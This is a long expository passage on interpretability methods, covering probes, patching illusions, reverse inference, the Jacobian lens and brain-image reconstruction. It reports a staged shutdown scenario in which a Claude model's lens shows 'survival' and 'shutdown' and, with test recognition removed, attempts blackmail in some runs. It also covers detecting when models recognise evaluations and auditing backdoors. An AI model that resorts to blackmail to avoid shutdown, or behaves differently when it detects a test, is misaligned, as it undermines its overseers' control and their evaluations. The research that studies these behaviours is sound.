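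In real models, a probe's weights and its activation pattern can point in very different directions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares them for 150 probes in two models. The activation pattern was almost the same vector as the difference between the class averages, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99. The weights had a median similarity to the pattern of 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weights were also less stable. When each probe was trained on five overlapping portions of the data, the least similar pair of weight vectors typically had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for both the patterns and the differences between class averages.

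The close match between patterns and differences in averages partly follows from algebra. The two are exactly proportional for linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, and often nearly so for other linear classifiers. The match is still useful, because a researcher can get the pattern by subtracting one average from the other.

Subtracting averages doesn't guarantee that steering will work, because the effect depends on how later layers process the added vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors built from pairs of contrasting examples worked better when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions and the two classes were well separated along the average difference. Inconsistency in the direction of the differences was a bigger problem than inconsistency in their size. If half the pairs differ by (1, 1)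 and half by (1, −1), the average is (1, 0), which matches neither difference.

### Properties a model doesn't need

Language models also retain information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still decode the property. Much of this information came from the word embeddings the models started with, which is consistent with the high scores that probes achieve on random networks. They also inserted a property at random into half the inputs, and probes could decode that too, as Ivanova and colleagues recount.

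Information in the residual stream tends to persist unless a layer cancels it, and training puts little pressure on the model to remove harmless information.

A more direct test is to delete a property and see whether the model gets worse. In 2021 Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues called this amnesic probing. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, then removed the part of each activation that lay along the probe's weights:

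*h*′ = *h* − (*w* · *h* / |*w*|²) *w*

A new probe could usually still find the property in another direction, so they repeated the procedure until linear probes failed. Then they ran the rest of BERT on the altered activations and measured how well it predicted missing words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Across properties, how well a probe could decode a property didn't predict how much removing it hurt BERT's predictions.

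Amnesic probing can mislead because removing part of speech may also remove information that goes with it, such as the identity of common words. A drop in performance therefore doesn't have to come from the loss of grammar. Ivanova and colleagues add that a drop can't be used to tell where the model processes a property. Removing part of speech from an early layer will hurt performance even if the model only uses it several layers later.

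Conversely, the property may survive in a form that linear probes can't read. Suppose a number is +1 or −1 when a feature is absent and +3 or −3 when it is present, with both signs equally common. The average is zero in both cases, so comparing averages can't detect the feature, but the number's square is 1 when the feature is absent and 9 when it is present. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found a case of this kind in image models. After two standard methods of linear erasure, a decoder using squares and products of the activations recovered the supposedly deleted information.

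### Decoding compared with intervention

Fel and colleagues also trained models to stop using a concept while allowing them to keep encoding it. In their training photographs of land birds and water birds, the background always matched the type of bird, so a model could succeed by using either. They added a penalty on the background concept's influence on the model's output. In the notation used earlier, the penalty pushes *u* · *a* towards zero but allows *a* to remain large. The models then performed about as well as possible on the hardest combinations of bird and background.

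They applied similar penalties to medical images and to sycophancy in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In most settings, a newly trained linear probe could still recover the concept afterwards. So a model can largely stop relying on a concept while a probe still detects it, and the probe's accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the change.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, compared decodability with causal effect in a model without this special training. GPT-2 small completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". On average, it gave the correct name a logit (the score before softmax) 3.73 higher than the other name's. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the end of the sentence and found features that were far more active when one particular name was the answer.

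These features looked excellent by the usual standard, but removing one reduced the preference for its name by only about 0.7 logits. With 15 of them removed at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. Features that were more selective for one name also tended to have weaker causal effects, with a correlation of −0.56. For 15 features, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.83 to −0.07, so the relationship could be weak. Part of it may also come from measuring selectivity as a ratio, which can be extreme just because a feature barely activates for the other names.

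When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features' effects on the answer shrank considerably, even where their activity did not shrink. A researcher who checked only whether the features still responded to the right names would have missed this. The result comes from one small model and one task, and Munigety's claim that it is typical of real language models goes well beyond that evidence.

### When interventions mislead

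The 98% figure doesn't prove that the model did not use the 15 features. They accounted for only 31% of the variance in the activations, so the name may have remained available in the rest. If two components each suffice to produce an answer, removing either one alone leaves the answer unchanged, and a researcher who tests them separately will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination and consider it a central difficulty for causal methods.

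Networks can also compensate for the damage. Using the same task with Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that when they disabled the attention heads that normally copy the right name, other heads took over. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and named it the hydra effect. Removing components in groups as well as one at a time can reveal some of this redundancy, but the number of groups grows too quickly to test them all.

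Interventions can also have effects that don't show how a model normally works. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. Subspace patching copies only the part along a chosen direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 how subspace patching can create an illusion. Suppose that channel 1 is +1 when the answer is Mary and −1 when it is John, but no later part of the network uses it. Channel 2 determines the output but is always 0 on these prompts. The activation is then (−1, 0) when the answer is John and (1, 0) when it is Mary.

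Now a researcher patches along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2, copying from the Mary run into the John run:

(−1, 0) + [*v* · (2, 0)] *v* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch has taken a difference from a channel the network ignores and moved it into channel 2, which is normally inactive. Channel 2 has gone from 0 to 1, so the output changes, and the diagonal misleadingly appears to carry the name. Makelov and colleagues found directions that behaved like this in GPT-2 small, on the same task with names.

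Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it also covered some intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated its directions. They have a point about the definition, since a real representation may be spread over several channels, with later layers using only some of them. Finding a component that later layers don't use is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a direction.

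The arithmetic of the two-channel case holds regardless, and researchers can check for the problem by patching the entire activation. Here, copying the entire activation from the Mary run gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged. If patching one direction has a large effect but patching the entire activation has almost none, the researcher has probably switched on a pathway that the model wasn't using.

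## What follows when a lens returns a word or a scan shows an active region?

Even if a system uses a signal, the signal can mean different things on different occasions. A brain region may take part in several mental processes, and a lens may return the same word for several reasons. Neuroscientists call inferring a mental process from brain activity "reverse inference", and they have argued about it for two decades.

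### Broca's area

Most brain imaging experiments reason forwards. Researchers give people a task that involves disgust, say, and find that a region called the insula becomes active. Reverse inference starts from the activity: the insula is active during some new task, so the participants must have felt disgust. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the psychologist Russell Poldrack pointed out that such a conclusion is certain only if nothing else activates the region. Otherwise the activity just changes the probability, by an amount that Bayes' theorem gives:

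P(state | signal) = P(signal | state) P(state) / [P(signal | state) P(state) + P(signal | no state) P(no state)]

Poldrack applied this to Broca's area, a frontal region long associated with speech, using a database of published results. The area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). If language and no language are equally likely beforehand, activity in the area raises the probability of language to 69%. But only 27% of the comparisons in the database involved language, and from that starting point the probability rises to 45%. In both cases the activity multiplies the odds of language by about 2.3, the ratio of 19% to 8.5%. A likelihood ratio of this size is weak evidence.

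### 160 right and 980 wrong

The same arithmetic applies to a lens. Suppose a safety team treats the word "fake" near the top of a lens's list as a sign that a language model has recognised a test. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the model recognises a test in 2% of all conversations, and that the word appears there in 80% of those conversations and 10% of the rest.

The model recognises a test in 200 of 10,000 conversations, and the word appears in 160 of those 200. It also appears in 980 of the other 9,800. So when the word appears, the probability that the model has recognised a test is 160 / 1,140, or about 14%. That is seven times the base rate of 2% and a good reason to read the conversation, but the team would be wrong about six times out of seven if it took the word as proof.

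A more sensitive lens would hardly help. Even if the word appeared in every conversation where the model recognised a test, the probability would rise only to 17%. To reach 90%, the team would have to reduce the share of other conversations in which the word appears from 10% to less than 0.2%.

A second word can help if it adds separate evidence. If "simulation" had the same rates as "fake" and appeared independently of it, seeing both would raise the probability to 57%. But related words tend to appear together in a lens, so the second often adds little. Searching many passages for the word also makes a false hit more likely, just as testing many brain regions does.

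### Replies to Poldrack

Some researchers defended reverse inference. Florian Hutzler argued in 2014 that Poldrack's calculation ignores the task. A region that responds to many processes across the literature may respond to only one of those that a particular task could plausibly involve, which makes the inference much stronger. The same year, the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed comparing how well two specific hypotheses predict the activity, which doesn't require a base rate. Both replies make sense, but both still require knowing how often the signal appears under the alternatives.

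Large databases can provide such estimates. In 2011 Tal Yarkoni and colleagues, including Poldrack, released Neurosynth, which automatically extracted the locations of activity and the frequency of terms such as "pain" from 3,489 articles. It could estimate from these data how strongly activity at a location predicts each term. But a term in an article is a rough substitute for a person's mental state, and the estimates depend on which studies scientists chose to run.

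A dispute in 2015 showed how easy it is to misread such a database. Lieberman and Eisenberger used Neurosynth to claim that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. Tor Wager and colleagues, including Yarkoni and Poldrack, objected that many other kinds of study also report activity in the region. They added that the statistic behind the claim measured the strength of the evidence for an association, not selectivity.

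Another reply is to use a whole pattern of activity instead of one region. A pattern can be much more diagnostic, but only against the alternatives that researchers have tested. In 2009, Poldrack, Halchenko and Hanson trained a classifier to identify which of eight tasks a person was doing. It was right for 80% of people who were not in its training data, where chance was 13%. In 2013, Wager's team published a pattern for physical pain that distinguished painful heat from harmless warmth with at least 94% sensitivity and specificity, and physical pain from the pain of social rejection with 85% sensitivity and 73% specificity. The likelihood ratio is about 16 against warmth but about 3 against rejection.

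### Three ways to turn an activation into words

Lenses differ in how they account for the layers between an activation and the model's output. The simplest, the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips those layers:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*h*))

Here *h* is the activation, norm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and *W*ᵤ is the matrix that converts the final vector into a score for each token. The method assumes the middle layers represent a word in the same direction as the final layer. The method works fairly well in late layers and badly in early ones.

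The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*Ah* + *b*))

Training chooses the matrix *A* and the constants *b* so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as

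Jacobian lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*ᵤ norm(*Jh*)), where *J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

The matrix *J* records how much each number in the final vector changes after a slight change to each number in the activation. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand ordinary texts of 128 tokens and include effects on later positions as well as the current one. Setting *J* to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

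*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that a word's rank in the Jacobian lens depends only on a weighted sum of the activations. So the lens is in effect a set of linear probes, one for each vocabulary token, that needed no labels for training.

### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a model has to derive "spider" first. A lens that shows this intermediate step would be more informative than one that shows the answer early, but the tuned lens tends to show the answer.

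A simplified network shows why. Suppose the activation contains a number *x*, which is 2 if the model has computed "spider" and 0 otherwise. The later layers copy *x* into the final score for "spider" and add 10 to the score for "eight" whenever *x* is above 1.

| Word | Score when *x* = 0 | Score when *x* = 2 | Slope of a line through both | Slope at either point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
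| eight | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The tuned lens is fitted to the final scores, so it learns the slopes of 1 and 5. When *x* is 2, it gives "eight" a score of 10 and "spider" a score of 2. The Jacobian contains the slopes at each point. A tiny change in *x* doesn't flip the switch, so the Jacobian lens gives "eight" a score of 0 and "spider" a score of 2. Real networks have few such clean switches, and the Jacobian lens may pick up some of the answer.

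The Jacobian is closer to a causal measure than the tuned lens because it describes what happens when someone changes the activation. The tuned lens can use anything in the activation that tends to occur with the output, even if the later layers ignore it. The Jacobian is also averaged over a thousand ordinary texts. Strengthening "spider" may well raise "8" on the spider prompt, but its most consistent effect across those texts should be to make the model more likely to say "spider". The measure is causal only for small changes. In the example, setting *x* to zero would remove "eight" from the output, but the slope does not show this.

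Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate "Mars", the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red", but in earlier layers it returned fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model. Across six types of prompt with a known intermediate word, the Jacobian lens ranked that word higher overall than the other two lenses did, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the types. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, as one would expect if it shows intermediate steps.

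### Swapping the spider for an ant

To test whether the model uses these intermediate words, Gurnee and colleagues edited them. Each token has its own direction at each layer. They measured how much of the activation lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else alone:

*h*′ = *h* + *V*(swapped *c* − *c*)

*V* holds the two directions and *c* the two amounts. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

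They repeated this on 50 questions with a known intermediate step, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swaps of the intermediate took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8", which would let the swap change the answer directly. An arithmetic example provides similar evidence. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens returned 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. Gurnee and colleagues then changed each value using differences between average activations instead of the lens, and the changes worked at the same depths.

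In a further experiment, the team tested whether the lens's directions are special. They built an ordinary probe for each intermediate concept by subtracting averages, then split it into two parts. One part, which they call the J-space component, was the best approximation of the probe using at most 25 of the lens's word directions. It accounted for only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. The table shows how often each swap produced the intended answer on 90 questions.

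| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 60% |
| The J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space component held at its original value | 6% |

This is good evidence that the model uses the words in the lens for this kind of reasoning, and much stronger evidence than a list of words alone. But the swaps often failed. In another test, the researchers applied the same swap, such as France for China, to questions about capitals, languages and so on, and only 76 of 192 trials succeeded. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps failed more often when the original word had been weak in the lens, as number words often were.

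Removing the directions of the logit and tuned lenses had about half as much effect on the multi-step questions as removing those of the Jacobian lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in describing the logit and tuned lenses as largely useless for interventions.

### What else could produce the word

The swaps show that some words in the lens affect some answers. But someone reading a list usually wants to know what a particular word means on one occasion, and other experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show why that is harder to determine.

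In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read Spanish passages and either named the language, named a famous author who wrote in it, or continued the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all three tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the text in fluent Spanish. In that task, the word was present but the model wasn't using it to choose the language.

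A word's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks the information either. When the model continued a text with line breaks at a fixed width, it needed to keep track of the number of characters in each line, but no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked for the count.

A word can also appear because the text contains something related to it. After the model had read only "shark", the list included "whale", "ocean" and "submarine". Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept appear more often than saying nothing about it, and in some tests merely mentioning the concept had almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it.

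The likelihood ratio must therefore vary greatly between cases. When the model was told to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" reached the top of the list. Such target words almost never appeared without the instruction, so seeing one was strong evidence. Words that fit the surrounding text are much weaker evidence.

In the paper's most dramatic example, a staged scenario, the model works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens returned "leverage" and "scandal", then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model spotting an opportunity for blackmail and seeing the shutdown as a threat to its existence. But the same words would also fit a model that was just following the plot. One could test this by making some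 other assistant the target of the shutdown and checking whether the words still appear. The words don't predict blackmail, which the unaltered model attempted in none of 180 runs across six such prompts.

The lens also returned "fake" and "fictional", and in this case the team intervened by removing the directions for a list of such words. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. After this change, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. This suggests that recognising the test had restrained it somewhat, although it still refused in the large majority of runs.

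Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It returns words without showing how they relate. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and nobody has measured how often this happens. The lens finds little in the first third of the model, which could reflect the model itself or a failure of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues also do not claim that monitoring these words would be enough to catch a misaligned model, because well-practised behaviour may bypass them.

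### A review and a commentary

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, for a public review. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda calls the paper fantastic and finds the evidence that models store intermediate results in such a workspace overwhelming. Nanda is more cautious about using the lens in practice, expecting it to be good at suggesting hypotheses, less good at confirming them, and prone to "many false positives", both from noise in the method and from people misreading its output. If the lens indicated that a model had recognised a test without saying so, Nanda would raise the probability that it had "by a moderate amount", which is how Poldrack would have people treat an active brain region.

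Nanda also questions the blackmail result. Removing the direction for "fake" makes the model less likely to write "fake", and not writing that it is being tested may by itself change how the model behaves. The experiment therefore can't cleanly separate a silent thought from its effect on the text.

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated parts of the work with an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and a lens built from only 25 texts. The results for prompts in several languages and for typing errors replicated. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported thinking of. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, and Nanda suggests that mistakes in the replication or a weaker model may be the cause.

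The main test, multi-step recall, gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the intermediate worked to some extent, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If the model represents Paris as roughly France plus "capital city", swapping France for another country changes the answer without any second step of reasoning. Anthropic's timing test is evidence against this explanation in Claude, but the Qwen replication can't rule it out. The blog post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failure on a much smaller and older model. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how their findings depend on model size.

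Part of the noise comes from the averaging. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) argues that most of the useful signal comes from a small share of the position pairs in a text, and proposes leaving out the rest.

In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache address a different question. They helped develop the theory that inspired the original paper, in which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once through a "global workspace". They see close parallels in Claude, where the words in the lens are available for report, only a few coherent ideas fit at one time, and many parts of the model read from them.

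Dehaene and Naccache also list differences between Claude and the human brain. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace suddenly and completely, a process called ignition. Their first draft said that the paper had not demonstrated ignition in Claude. Anthropic then tested the model with ambiguous inputs, and in the later layers it settled sharply on one interpretation. Dehaene and Naccache still consider ignition not fully demonstrated. Claude also lacks a body, lasting memories of past events, and the loops that keep the brain active without any input.

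Whether any of this bears on consciousness depends on the theory. For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, so no further inference is necessary. If a workspace only accompanies consciousness in people, then concluding that Claude is conscious because it has one is another reverse inference, and nobody knows how often a workspace occurs without consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

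The commentary is less careful about individual words. It treats "fake" and "fraud" in the lens output as covert thoughts and the technique as a kind of "mind reading", but doesn't address how often such words appear for other reasons.

### Which words count as a hit

A researcher who turns a list of words into a measurement has to choose which layers to read, how far down the list to look, and which words to look for, and each choice can change the result.

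When Gurnee and colleagues had the model read a long list of unrelated words, they counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in a wide band. By that standard, about six of the words were present at once, but only one or two were present at any single layer.

The cutoff can also affect comparisons between lenses. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted the prompts on which a word the model had suppressed was still in a lens's top ten. The count was 25 for the Jacobian lens and 21 for the logit lens. Ni and Zou reported a much bigger gap when they tested models that had abandoned an answer to agree with a majority. They looked for the fact behind the original answer, such as Spain when the question asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. They counted a hit when one of the fact's main words was in the top 100, then subtracted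 the hit rate for a control fact of the same kind that appeared nowhere in the conversation. In three models that gave in, the Jacobian lens scored 0.85, 0.22 and 0.24, while the logit lens never exceeded 0.06. Much of this apparent gap came from the cutoff. When they compared ranks without one, the logit lens also put the original fact above the control, by about as much as the Jacobian lens in one model and slightly more in another.

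The control fact was important because a question about one country evidently makes other countries more likely to appear, which a comparison with random words would have missed. In the layers used for the first model, the control facts appeared in the top 100 between 2% and 5% of the time. One might expect an irrelevant word to appear there less than 0.1% of the time, because the top 100 is less than 0.1% of the vocabulary.

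Ni and Zou also found that a lens can miss something known to be there. They told a model to report a particular letter regardless of its own answer, then used the lens to look for the model's own answer at a layer chosen in advance. That answer ranked first in none of 1,000 cases.

For recognising tests, Gurnee and colleagues fixed a short list of words and a long list of controls:

score = average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" − average log-probability of 100 unrelated words

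The controls, which include "recipe" and "guitar", cancel out anything that affects all words alike. The team acknowledges that they can't remove the effect of a conversation about novels, which would raise "fictional" simply because of its topic. The average score was higher for 10 of 16 evaluations than for ordinary chats with Claude.

The team also compared the score with the judgements of a verbalizer, which had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken recognition of a test. The AUROC was 0.853, but only 0.2% of positions were flagged. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the flagged positions would also catch about a quarter of the others, and fewer than one hit in 100 would be a flagged position. The verbalizer's judgements may be wrong, so these figures measure only agreement between the two methods.

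Donnelly and colleagues tried the same two-word score on the model they had trained to mark its answer when it recognised a test. They compared that score with one based on a longer list of words about testing, minus a list about ordinary use. The table gives the AUROC just before the model began to reason.

| Prompts | Two words | Longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (messages from real users) | 0.676 | 0.821 |
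| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

The two-word score was barely better than chance. One likely reason is that this model mostly responds to exam-style questions, which aren't fictional. "Fictional" and "simulation" fit a staged blackmail plot much better. The longer lists did better, but 0.717 was the best of many scores, so it is probably too high. The BBH prompts also still had their telltale first words.

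A word list works only if someone has guessed how the model would name the state. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin acknowledge this limitation in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), where they search for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They compared a model with a backdoor to the original model, used a lens to convert the differences into words, and checked how high a word naming the backdoor ranked, but a real auditor wouldn't know that word.

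Gurnee and colleagues told an automated auditor that an idea is more credible if it appears at several layers. Results from Petrowitsch and colleagues cast doubt on this common rule of thumb. When they read differences in weights through the Jacobian lens, the same unrelated words rose at many layers. To find out which words pointed to a backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One method had ranked the trigger first or second in some of the models with backdoors, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, so the high rank was not evidence of a backdoor.

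## How much of a fluent output comes from the generator?

A lens returns separate words that the reader has to connect. Other readouts use a generator to return a finished picture or paragraph. A generator is a model that has learned from a huge number of pictures or texts and can produce something fluent from very little information. A convincing output therefore doesn't show how much of it came from the brain or network under study. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began to reconstruct what people were seeing from their brain activity.

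### From a scan to a picture

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, describe image reconstruction as a chain of three parts: a translator, latent features and a generator. The latent features are a list of numbers that describes the picture. The translator, often a linear regression, predicts them from brain activity, and the generator turns them into an image.

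They tested two methods from 2023, one by Takagi and Nishimoto and one by Ozcelik and VanRullen, called Brain-Diffuser. Both use features from CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. During training, the translator learns to predict the CLIP features of captions people wrote for each picture. During testing, it receives only brain activity. The methods also predict visual features, which give a rough first image. A diffusion model, which can draw realistic pictures from a text description, then redraws this image to fit the predicted caption features.

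Both teams had used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI recordings from people looking at photographs. There, the methods again produced pictures with the right subject, and Brain-Diffuser also captured most of the layout. Shirakawa and colleagues then switched to Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures come from categories absent from the training pictures. The output still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. Even when people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic pictures. An older method called iCNN, which adjusts an image until its features match the predicted ones, produced faithful reconstructions on both datasets.

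This comparison isn't neutral, because Kamitani's laboratory produced the critique, developed iCNN and collected Deeprecon. Deeprecon also has only 1,200 training pictures, compared with nearly 9,000 for one person in the other dataset. A test within the original dataset avoids both problems.

### Forty subjects

Shirakawa and colleagues mapped the caption features of the Natural Scenes Dataset and found about 40 clusters, each of which they could describe in a word, such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The test pictures fell into the same clusters as the training pictures. For the test pictures they examined, the training set also contained pictures with a very similar layout.

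They then removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tested the translator on pictures from that cluster. As a control, they trained it on the same number of pictures with no cluster removed. When the translator was trained without skiing pictures, for example, its predictions for skiing tended to land in other clusters. Its accuracy at identifying the removed cluster was often 0%, compared with 2.5% by chance, and was much higher in the control. So on this dataset the translator works mostly as a classifier that chooses among the subjects in its training data.

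The translator was also poor at identifying individual pictures within familiar subjects. Shirakawa and colleagues compared each prediction with the true features of the test picture and of all 8,859 training pictures. The CLIP prediction was almost never closest to the test picture. The test is severe because some training pictures were nearly the same as the test picture, but predictions of the features that iCNN uses did moderately well on it.

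### Teapots from giraffes and airplanes

The mathematics of regression explains why a translator may be unable to predict a new subject. For a linear translator that uses the same voxels for every feature,

predicted features = *m*₁*y*₁ + *m*₂*y*₂ + … + *m*ₙ*y*ₙ

Here *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the features of the *n* training pictures, and the weights *m* depend on the new brain activity. Suppose three numbers describe a picture, and all the training pictures show either a giraffe, (1, 0, 0), or an airplane, (0, 1, 0). Every prediction then has zero as its third number. If someone looks at a teapot, (0, 0, 1), the translator can return only a mixture of giraffe and airplane, which the generator will draw realistically. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse.

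In *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) point out that the formula sets a strict limit only when there are fewer training pictures than features. With more pictures, predictions could in principle fall anywhere. In practice, regression favours the directions in which the training features vary most, so predictions still tend to stay near the training clusters.

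More varied training data can solve the problem. In simulations by Shirakawa and colleagues, a translator could identify a new cluster once it had trained on enough different ones, even when the total number of examples was fixed. The number of clusters it needed grew in proportion to the number of feature dimensions, not exponentially. Miyawaki and colleagues had shown in 2008 that such generalisation is possible with real brain data. They trained their decoder on 400 random patterns of 10 by 10 squares and could then reconstruct letters and shapes, because it predicted the contrast of each part of the image separately.

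However, a better translator wouldn't be enough for the newer methods to reproduce a picture. When Shirakawa and colleagues gave the generators a picture's true features instead of features predicted from brain activity, the two newer methods produced images with a similar meaning but a different appearance. iCNN produced images close to the original.

### The best of five

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test picture and showed the one most similar to the original, so they used the right answer to choose the result. To see how much this could contribute, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values among the test pictures, independently of the other voxels. This destroyed any link between the brain activity and what people had seen. They then ran the translators on the shuffled data, generated five images for each picture and kept the one closest to the original.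 Some of the results looked convincingly like the originals.

These were selected examples, so they don't show how often noise gives a good match. Even occasional matches would be enough to fill a figure. With 40 equally common subjects, a picture of a random subject has a 2.5% chance of matching the original, and the best of five such pictures has a chance of up to about 12%. Among 1,000 test pictures, that could mean more than a hundred matches. Ozcelik and VanRullen did not select their images in this way.

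The methods do decode some information from the brain. A translator has to read the category from brain activity to draw a giraffe when someone is looking at one, and it can't do that reliably with shuffled data. Shirakawa and colleagues accept such pictures as illustrations of decoded meaning but object to calling them reconstructions. A viewer can't tell that "giraffe" came from the brain and that the pose, the grass and the light came from the generator.

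### Sentences from noise

A language model can hide a weak brain signal in the same way. In 2024 Jo and colleagues examined models that translate EEG into text. Earlier studies had often tested such models with teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct preceding words while it predicts the next one. This is normal in training, but in real use nobody knows the correct words. A language model can continue "The film was nominated for an Academy" with "Award" without any EEG. When Jo and colleagues replaced the EEG with random noise, the models could score about as well as they had on real recordings.

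### Choosing a test that a generator can't pass alone

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses likelihood ratios with invented numbers to argue against judging reconstructions by appearance. Suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of images that don't depend on the details of the brain activity. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence. Now suppose the test is to use the reconstruction to pick the original from 100 candidates. If a genuine reconstruction succeeds 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, the ratio is 90.

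The test has to be hard, though. Researchers often ask only whether a reconstruction is closer to the original than to one other picture. If a method always recognises the category but guesses within it, and the test set has *k* equally common categories, its accuracy will be

accuracy = (1/*k*) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/*k*) × 1

That comes to 75% for two categories, 95% for ten and almost 99% for 40. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend choosing the wrong candidates from the same category as the original.

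The measure of similarity also matters. In a reanalysis of a study by Koide-Majima and colleagues, described by Kamitani and Shirakawa, whose group carried it out, images built from predicted CLIP features looked quite different from the originals. A two-way comparison that also used CLIP features still picked the right original about 75% of the time, while a pixel comparison was close to chance. CLIP can also do worse than people. Zhang and colleagues report that people matched iCNN's reconstructions of imagined pictures with the right original 66% of the time, while an automatic comparison with CLIP scored the same images at 42%, where chance is nominally 50%.

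Zhang and colleagues also propose a null-signal test. It runs the finished pipeline on brain activity from a different trial and measures how far the score falls:

neural dependence = score with the right activity − score with another trial's activity

Suppose a method scores 0.80, where chance is 0.50. The score drops to 0.52 when the method is given brain activity from a different category, but only to 0.76 when it is given activity from a different picture in the same category. Dividing these drops of 0.28 and 0.04 by the 0.30 the method scored above chance shows that 93% of its success depended on having activity from the right category, and only 13% on having activity for the right picture. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that such a control, like a permutation test, should repeat the entire analysis, including any choice of the best image.

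Zhang and colleagues haven't yet validated their measure on independent data. They checked ten studies of imagined pictures for a control of this general kind. One reported it in full and five in part. They scored what each study reported, not the study's quality.

### How a verbalizer reads an activation

Verbalizers are the language-model counterpart of the image generator. The simplest approach, Patchscopes, replaces one activation in a second run of a language model with an activation from the target model. The prompt for the second run might contain "The name of the city is", and the model's continuation serves as the description of the inserted activation. When both runs use the same model, this needs no training.

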